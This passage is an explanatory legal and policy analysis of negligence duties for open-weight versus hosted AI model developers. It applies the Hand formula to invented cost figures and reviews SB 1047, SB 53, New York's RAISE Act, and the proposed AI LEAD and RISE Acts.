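Suppose a second developer has an identical model but keeps it on its own computers. If something went wrong, it could correct the model for everybody, which would prevent 80% of the harm. The early precaution would then make a difference only to the remaining 20%, and would be worth

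20% × $4 million = $0.8 million

That is less than the $2 million cost, so the second developer does not have to take the precaution.

| Release | Expected harm without the precaution | Expected harm with it | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| Hosted, with later correction | $2 million | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |

The same standard of care therefore requires more testing from the open developer than from the host, even if both give their models away. The host may test less only if it watches for trouble and corrects the model effectively. Ignoring reports of dangerous answers would itself be careless. If corrections could prevent only 40% of the harm, the precaution would be worth $2.4 million to the host, and it too would have to take it. This could easily happen with a sudden disaster, which might be over before anybody could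 correct the model.

#### Adding the benefits of openness

A court should count an open model's benefits against a precaution only to the extent that the precaution would reduce them. Suppose that filtering out research on viruses made the model less useful to hospital laboratories, costing the public $3 million. The total burden would then be $5 million, more than the $4 million of harm prevented, and the open developer could reasonably leave the research in. But if a test would not reduce the model's value to the public, the developer cannot skip it merely because the model is worth billions.

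The benefits matter more to the decision to publish the weights at all. With the precaution, the open release costs $8 million, made up of $6 million in expected harm and $2 million for the precaution. The hosted service costs $2 million in expected harm. Publishing is therefore reasonable only if the open release is worth at least $6 million more to the public than the hosted service.

OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially useful for healthcare in places where cost and privacy are obstacles, since a clinic can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can also study the weights directly. Ramakrishnan says that a model with hacking abilities may help defenders find and fix weaknesses more than it helps attackers, in which case publishing it could reduce total harm.

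Nobody can measure such benefits precisely, and some judges would hesitate to let a jury decide whether a company should have published a model. But a release can be negligent if no precaution would make it safe enough. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

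#### When the developer cannot pay

A developer may have little reason to take the precautions the Hand formula requires if the harm would cost more than the developer owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. Spending $10 million on safety would reduce the risk from 2% to 1%, $50 million would reduce it to 0.5%, and $200 million would reduce it to 0.1%. Under the Hand formula, the developer should spend the $200 million, because that costs $150 million more than the $50 million option but prevents another $800 million in expected harm.

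However, the developer can lose only its $5 billion. If it spent $10 million, its expected liability would be 1% of that $5 billion, or $50 million, so a $200 million programme would cost far more than it could save. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence still gives such a developer a better incentive than strict liability, because a careful developer may escape liability. On these figures, that incentive could lead the developer to spend $50 million if it expected that amount to satisfy a court, but not $200 million.

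### Models that act like human wrongdoers

Even a well-tested model may harm someone, and the injured person must then prove that the developer owed them a duty and breached it. Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to American negligence law to make this easier.

The first is to extend the duty of care to conduct, such as fraud, that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. Ramakrishnan compares a developer's position under existing law to that of a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts talking about the markets. If a stranger invests on the parrot's advice and loses money, the trader owes the stranger nothing.

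Ramakrishnan thinks a developer should owe more than the trader, because the developer made the thing that caused the loss. Leading developers have also promised governments they will guard against such behaviour, and people who deal with a persuasive model depend on its developer's care. The closest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who committed fraud.

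This duty would be narrower than a general duty to avoid financial loss or distress. Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty over distress partly because users could then sue a company for retiring a chatbot they had grown attached to. Someone who paid a penalty after getting bad tax advice would probably still have no claim, because an honest mistake about tax is not a crime. The precedent also fits a hosted model better than an open one, because a developer cannot supervise a model on somebody else's computer the way an investment bank can watch its employees and dismiss them. With open weights, the developer would be at fault only if it released a model that it knew, or should have known, was prone to fraud.

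Ramakrishnan's second proposed change would reduce the evidence an injured person needs. When a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, without evidence of exactly what went wrong. Under a similar rule for AI, a person who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without other evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

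This could help people who cannot find an expert willing to testify against the AI industry. Much depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests conduct that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it, or conduct that violates a clear expectation of safety. The patient in the painkiller example would have to rely on the second definition, since accidentally giving someone the wrong dose is not usually a crime. People surely expect a model not to double the safe dose of a common medicine. A plausible but wrong diagnosis is different, because careful doctors make such mistakes too.

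Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability would lead developers to make their models refuse far too many questions about doses. The malfunction rule reduces that danger because a developer with good evidence of care can still win.

### After strangers have altered the model

Ramakrishnan does not discuss how the malfunction rule would apply to altered copies of a model, where it would be harder to justify. A jury can infer carelessness from a malfunction because models do not usually behave so badly when their developers are careful. If a stranger has retrained the model, the same behaviour may be the stranger's fault.

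Open weights help with this problem because the original model remains available. An expert can put the same question to the original and the altered copy many times and compare the answers. If both give the wrong dose about equally often, the alteration probably did not cause the error, and the inference against the original developer is as strong as before. If only the altered copy gives the wrong dose, the inference points to whoever altered it. A court could reasonably require the injured person to produce the original model's answers before it applies the malfunction rule.

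That comparison would not settle every case, because the claimant might argue that the developer should have made the model harder to alter or should not have published it. But a malfunction in an altered copy is poor evidence that the developer was careless in either way. The claimant would need to know what the developer had learned about altered versions before release. OpenAI tried to learn about altered versions of gpt-oss before releasing it.

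The wider duty holds up better when others alter the model, because it applies to the decision to release it. If a small and predictable change would make an AI sales assistant defraud people, a careful developer might have to consider that before publishing it. But the duty should not cover every fraud that people commit with an altered model. Ramakrishnan says a programmer who teaches a young person to code should rarely be liable if the pupil later uses those skills for fraud. Similarly, a university that carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases should normally be liable rather than the original developer. The developer's position would be worse if it had reason to expect the university to be careless. A developer that publishes weights for everyone can be certain that some of the people who alter its model will be careless, even though it has no particular university in mind.

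### Industry custom and safety documents

A developer can argue that it was careful because it tested its model as thoroughly as its competitors did. Under the ordinary American standard, industry custom is useful evidence but does not decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Custom would carry more weight under a professional standard, like the one many courts apply to blood banks.

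Wallace and colleagues say that for earlier open-weight releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, developers estimated possible harm from how often the published model refused unsafe requests. If that was the custom in 2024, it ignored the main danger of publishing weights. The gpt-oss tests alone do not establish a new custom, but they show that a developer can test altered versions before release, and OpenAI published its approach partly to guide others. Like the tug owners, a large company that did less in 2026 could not safely rely on its competitors having done less too.

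A small developer has a better excuse for skipping this test. Fully simulating the attacker OpenAI imagined could cost more than a million dollars, an absurd expense for a student making a minor change to an existing model. The law does not lower the standard because the student is poor, but the Hand formula may still excuse the student, because a minor change probably adds little risk.

The results of such tests also go out of date. gpt-oss could not give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but Ramakrishnan notes that in June 2026 OpenAI reported that another of its models could. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within 18 months. A developer cannot justify publishing a stronger model by citing OpenAI's 2025 findings.

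A developer's safety documents can help either side in a lawsuit. When the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, they alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and cited its published safety results. The gpt-oss documents could help OpenAI by showing that it searched for danger, but they could also help a plaintiff by showing that it foresaw malicious alteration, knew that the models often stated falsehoods and rejected some of the advice it received.

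Nobel and colleagues fear that this discourages developers from publishing their tests. Ramakrishnan worries that it also discourages testing itself, since a record of known risks can support punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. Negligence law partly addresses this, because failing to run an obvious test can itself be careless, but the claimant must still prove what the test would have found. Courts could reduce the problem by giving credit to developers that test and publish the results, and by treating unexplained ignorance of a well-known danger as evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts can solve it alone and wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers investigate the risks.

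### Warnings and staged release

Warnings are easy to give, and they work best when the reader can do something about the danger. OpenAI's advice to filter the models' reasoning is useful to a company building an app. Its warning about medical use is less useful to the app's customers, who may never see the model card, and it is also very general. If a developer knew that its model recommended double the correct dose of one painkiller, telling people to consult a doctor would not be an adequate substitute for naming the drug or correcting the fault.

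A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is can release it in stages. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it published the smallest version of its GPT-2 language model in February and held back the larger ones because it worried about misuse. A developer can also give different people different kinds of access, for example by letting trusted researchers examine the weights while everyone else uses a hosted version. In 2026 Anthropic gave a model with powerful hacking abilities to selected organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely.

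Releasing a model in stages is most valuable when the last step is irreversible. In the invented example, the open release still carried $6 million in expected harm after the precaution. Suppose that hosting the model for six months first would reveal the faults responsible for half of that harm, and that the delay would cost the public $1 million. Reasonable care would then require waiting, because it would prevent $3 million in harm for $1 million. A fault such as a wrong painkiller dose might emerge during those months, when the developer could still correct it for everyone.

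The developer learns much less about misuse from a period of hosting, because users of a hosted model cannot alter it as freely as people who have the weights. It would learn more by giving the weights to a few trusted testers, but one of them might leak the model, as happened with Meta's first Llama. Staging also does little good if the developer has already fixed the final release date and will release the weights regardless of what it learns before then.

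## California's SB 1047 and later bills: one duty for open and closed models, or two

In a negligence case, a court decides what a developer should have done only after someone is harmed. In 2024 the California Legislature tried to set out the duty in advance. Its *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047) would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, whether they sold access to a model or gave it away. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the laws that followed in California and New York mainly require disclosure.

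### Models, harms and duties under SB 1047

A model came under the bill if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and the computing cost more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the number of calculations. At first, few if any open models would have qualified. Meta's largest in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model for 2.1 million chip-hours, on chips that perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at full speed. That comes to about

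2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴

calculations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Stable Diffusion was far smaller still.

The bill covered only "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model's acts, under little human supervision, that would be crimes if a person committed them; and other harms of similar gravity. Harm to one patient from a wrong painkiller dose would have fallen far below that threshold, but the patient could still have sued for negligence because the bill left other legal duties in place.

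Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records of the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. These duties applied to any release for "commercial or public" use, whether or not the developer charged for the model. It also had to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, much as OpenAI chose to do for gpt-oss.

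A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer could not have defended itself merely by showing that its competitors did no better.

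The bill let the state's Attorney General sue for damages, but gave victims no new claim of their own. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the court could also impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training computing cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The bill also voided any contract term that waived this liability or passed it to users in return for access. Neither an "as is" clause nor an indemnity like NVIDIA's would have protected a developer from such a claim.

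### Altered copies and the shutdown duty

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model would have become responsible for the new version as its developer if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer's duty of care was meant to cover the modified model too. If a hospital spent $200,000 retraining an open model, the company that published the model would have needed to consider beforehand whether such changes could make a catastrophe more likely, but it would not have been automatically liable for whatever the hospital did.

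SB 1047 defined "derivative" poorly. Read literally, the definition covered a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excluded the cheap changes that strangers are most likely to make. A court would probably have treated this as a mistake, because the testing rules expressly covered later modifications and the bill counted fine-tuning as a modification.

The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and stopping every copy and derivative "controlled by" the developer. It did not extend to copies on other people's computers. The duties to protect derivatives from hackers and to report incidents involving them also covered only derivatives the developer controlled.

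SB 1047 set one standard of care for open and closed developers but required different things of them. A developer that hosted its model had to guard it and be ready to shut it down. A developer that published the weights had fewer duties afterwards, but it had to be able to justify the release without relying on being able to fix the model later.

### The open-source objections and the veto

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in August 2024 that SB 1047 would punish developers for misuse they could not predict. She also thought programmers would hesitate to build on open models that somebody could switch off.

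Legislators amended the bill several times that summer. They limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. They also required developers to take reasonable care instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety, which critics had read as close to a guarantee. The final bill reserved one of nine seats on a new supervisory board for a member of the open-source community.

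These changes answered the objection about shutdowns and protected most people who fine-tune models. The original developer still had to consider what strangers might do with its weights, and removing that duty would have defeated much of the bill's purpose. A careful developer should not publish a model if a small alteration would let it help novices build a biological weapon. The critics' stronger objection was that the duty was uncertain. Nobody had much experience testing altered models in 2024, so a developer could not be sure how much testing a court would expect.

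Some companies that did not publish weights also opposed SB 1047. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) gave other reasons for rejecting the bill and did not mention open source. He objected that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that its requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

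Newsom was right that size is a crude measure of danger, since people have done harm with a model as small as Stable Diffusion. But the size threshold would have spared students and small companies from having to assess every model they published, which a law based on danger alone would have required. His point about high-risk settings is harder to apply to open weights, because a developer that publishes a model does not choose where other people use it. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied to the veto that voluntary commitments by AI companies are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

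### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on regulating the most powerful models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Li was one of the group's leaders. Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, despite Newsom's earlier criticism, but drops the $100 million minimum cost. As computing becomes cheaper, the law could therefore apply to smaller companies than SB 1047 would have, unless the legislature changes the threshold. A person counts as a "frontier developer" only if they used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves, so a student who lightly retrains a very large open model should fall outside the law.

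All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model. Large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The threshold counts revenue from any source, including that of affiliated companies. A company that earns billions from advertising is therefore a large developer even if it gives its model away, while a start-up that earns $400 million selling access to its model is not.

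Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it under SB 53, because the law's definition of "deploy" includes letting others copy or modify a model. But the law does not require developers to use reasonable care in deciding whether to publish. The legislature declared that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but that statement creates no right to sue. Negligence law still applies, and if a developer ignored its own plan and somebody was hurt, the plan could become evidence against the developer.

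Some of the rules affect open models differently. A large developer's plan must cover the security of unreleased weights, so this duty has little effect once the weights are public. Developers must also report "unauthorized" modification of weights that leads to death or injury. Retraining an open model under its licence is authorized, so the developer might not have to report a resulting death or injury unless the harm was catastrophic or somebody had lost control of the model.

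SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about dangerous information that people could have found elsewhere. Both bills exclude some risks from publicly available information, but SB 53 requires that the information be available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's instructions for making a weapon by showing that a rival's open model gives the same ones. Under SB 1047, it could have pointed to a smaller model that the bill did not cover.

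The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, drops that ban and copies most of SB 53, including its thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. It gives victims no right to sue under the Act, but they keep any claims they have under other laws. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027.

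The Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models, whether or not they publish the weights. The exemption may matter little for now, since few universities could afford to train a model on this scale.

### The AI LEAD and RISE proposals

Two bills in the US Congress deal more directly with compensation. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court for failing to take reasonable care in designing a system or warning about its risks. Developers would also be strictly liable if a system was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". The word "distribution" covers a free release, and the bill sets no minimum size and makes no exception for open models or hobbyists.

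All three people in the painkiller example could therefore bring the same claim. The person who paid a penalty after bad tax advice could too, since the bill also covers financial injury. Contract terms that unreasonably limit this liability would be unenforceable.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification" to its system. A change qualifies only if it alters the system's purpose or how people use it, and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A developer who publishes weights under a licence that permits any modification has arguably authorised all of them, and so could lose this defence.

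Under the bill, a business that uses a model, including a free one, could also be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A clinic would then have good reason to prefer a medical model from a company that could pay over one from an anonymous hobbyist. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States before making a model available there. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, including harm from weights that the developer can no longer recall.

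Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act of 2025*, by contrast, would create a safe harbour for developers whose models make mistakes while licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, are using them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer must publish an account of the model's training data, tests and limitations, along with the instructions that shape its behaviour, and update these documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new fault. The protection does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, so in practice it would excuse ordinary negligence.

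If a doctor used a qualifying model and passed on a dangerous dose, the patient could sue the doctor but not a developer who had only been careless. A patient who asked the model directly could still sue the developer. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) denies that this is "blanket immunity" and says professionals remain responsible for their advice. Developers of open models could meet the duty to update as easily as developers who host their models, because it requires a new document, not the recall of every copy.

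PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* records no action on the RISE Act since its introduction.

| Law or bill | Does size matter? | Does price matter? | Do open weights matter? | Does the purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, computing and its cost | No | Only in that some duties stop at copies the developer controls | No |
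| SB 53 | Yes, computing and revenue | No | No exception | No |
| RAISE Act | Yes, computing and revenue | No | No exception | Exempts academic research by universities |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | No | No | No exception, but permission to modify may weaken a defence | No |
| RISE Act (proposed) | No | No | No exception | Protects developers only when professionals use the model for clients |

None of the five makes an exception for open models as such, unlike the EU's AI Act, which excuses some of them from paperwork.

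### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI, but so far it has not. The White House issued an executive order in December 2025 aimed at curbing these laws, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To block one, the department would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

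In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

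A Senate draft would revive part of SB 1047 at the federal level. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators want developers of the most capable models to have a duty of care to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September nobody had published its text, so it was unclear whether it would treat open releases differently. The power to block releases would matter most for open-weight models, since the government could still order changes to a hosted model after its release.

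If Congress pre-empts state AI law, the wording of the clause could matter more to injured people than whether SB 53 survives, because SB 53 gives them no claim. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute overriding any state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not block an ordinary tort claim over a missing propeller guard. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a statute overriding state "requirements" for medical devices did block negligence claims. If Congress overrode state "requirements" for AI without creating a federal right to compensation, the patient with liver damage could lose a negligence claim however the developer had released the model.

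### The case for lighter duties

A company that sells access to a model can include the cost of testing and insurance in the price, but a developer who gives a model away may have no income to cover either. Insurance could also be harder to get, because an insurer cannot count the copies of a downloaded model or find out what people do with them. One serious claim could ruin a small developer, and even a successful defence might cost more than the developer owns.

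Uniform duties can also entrench large companies. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $20 million. If the smaller company stops publishing models, its users may have to pay the larger company for access to one.

A size threshold answers much of this argument. SB 1047 would not have applied to anyone who spent less than $100 million training a model, or less than $10 million fine-tuning one. The argument is stronger when applied to people who depend on large open models. A university that adapts a big company's free model would have no duties under such a law, but it would suffer if the company decided publishing was too risky.

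Atkinson, who was in-house counsel at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models, doubts that these models do as much good as their supporters claim. He accepts that they help researchers repeat experiments and study how models work, but finds little evidence that they benefit society more than proprietary ones or have ended the dominance of a few large companies. He therefore favours the same legal standards for open and proprietary models, with a safe harbour only for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. Wu's proposed exemption is broader because it would also protect non-commercial open-source projects unrelated to research.

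Many of the legal violations Atkinson discusses are breaches of copyright, privacy or contract that a developer commits while collecting data. It is hard to see why publishing the model afterwards should excuse them. The argument for treating open and closed developers identically is weaker when a model injures somebody, because an open developer cannot take all the precautions available to one that hosts its model.

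### The case for heavier duties

The best reason to demand more from developers of open models is that they cannot recall a dangerous one. They can only warn people, and criminals may learn from the warning which model to download.

Open models are also only months behind the best closed ones, according to late-2026 estimates by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka and the research group Epoch AI. A dangerous ability that a company keeps behind safeguards today may therefore be available without them within a year, leaving hospitals and power companies only that long to prepare.

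The short gap also weakens the case against any one developer. Suppose that publishing a model would cause $10 million of harm a month, and that a rival will publish an equally dangerous one in three months anyway. Withholding the first model would prevent at most $30 million of harm. If every developer reasons this way, none will withhold its model. A law that binds all of them can prevent more harm than one developer's restraint, which is a reason to legislate rather than rely on individual lawsuits.

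However, an American law might not bind some of the most important developers, because several leading open models, including Kimi K3, come from China. The AI LEAD Act's rules on foreign developers and the businesses that use their models would put pressure on honest American companies, but a criminal could still download the weights from a site abroad. Strict duties for American developers alone could leave users with about the same risk and fewer American models to choose from.

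Developers don't have perfect control over closed models either. Thieves can steal the weights, which is why SB 1047 would have required developers to protect them, and a hosted model can do serious damage before anyone notices. Some open models also don't justify expensive precautions. A developer can't recall a small translation model once people have downloaded it, but the model is very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. A heavier duty makes most sense for models that are both dangerous and about to leave their developer's control, and a threshold based only on computing power will sometimes miss such models.
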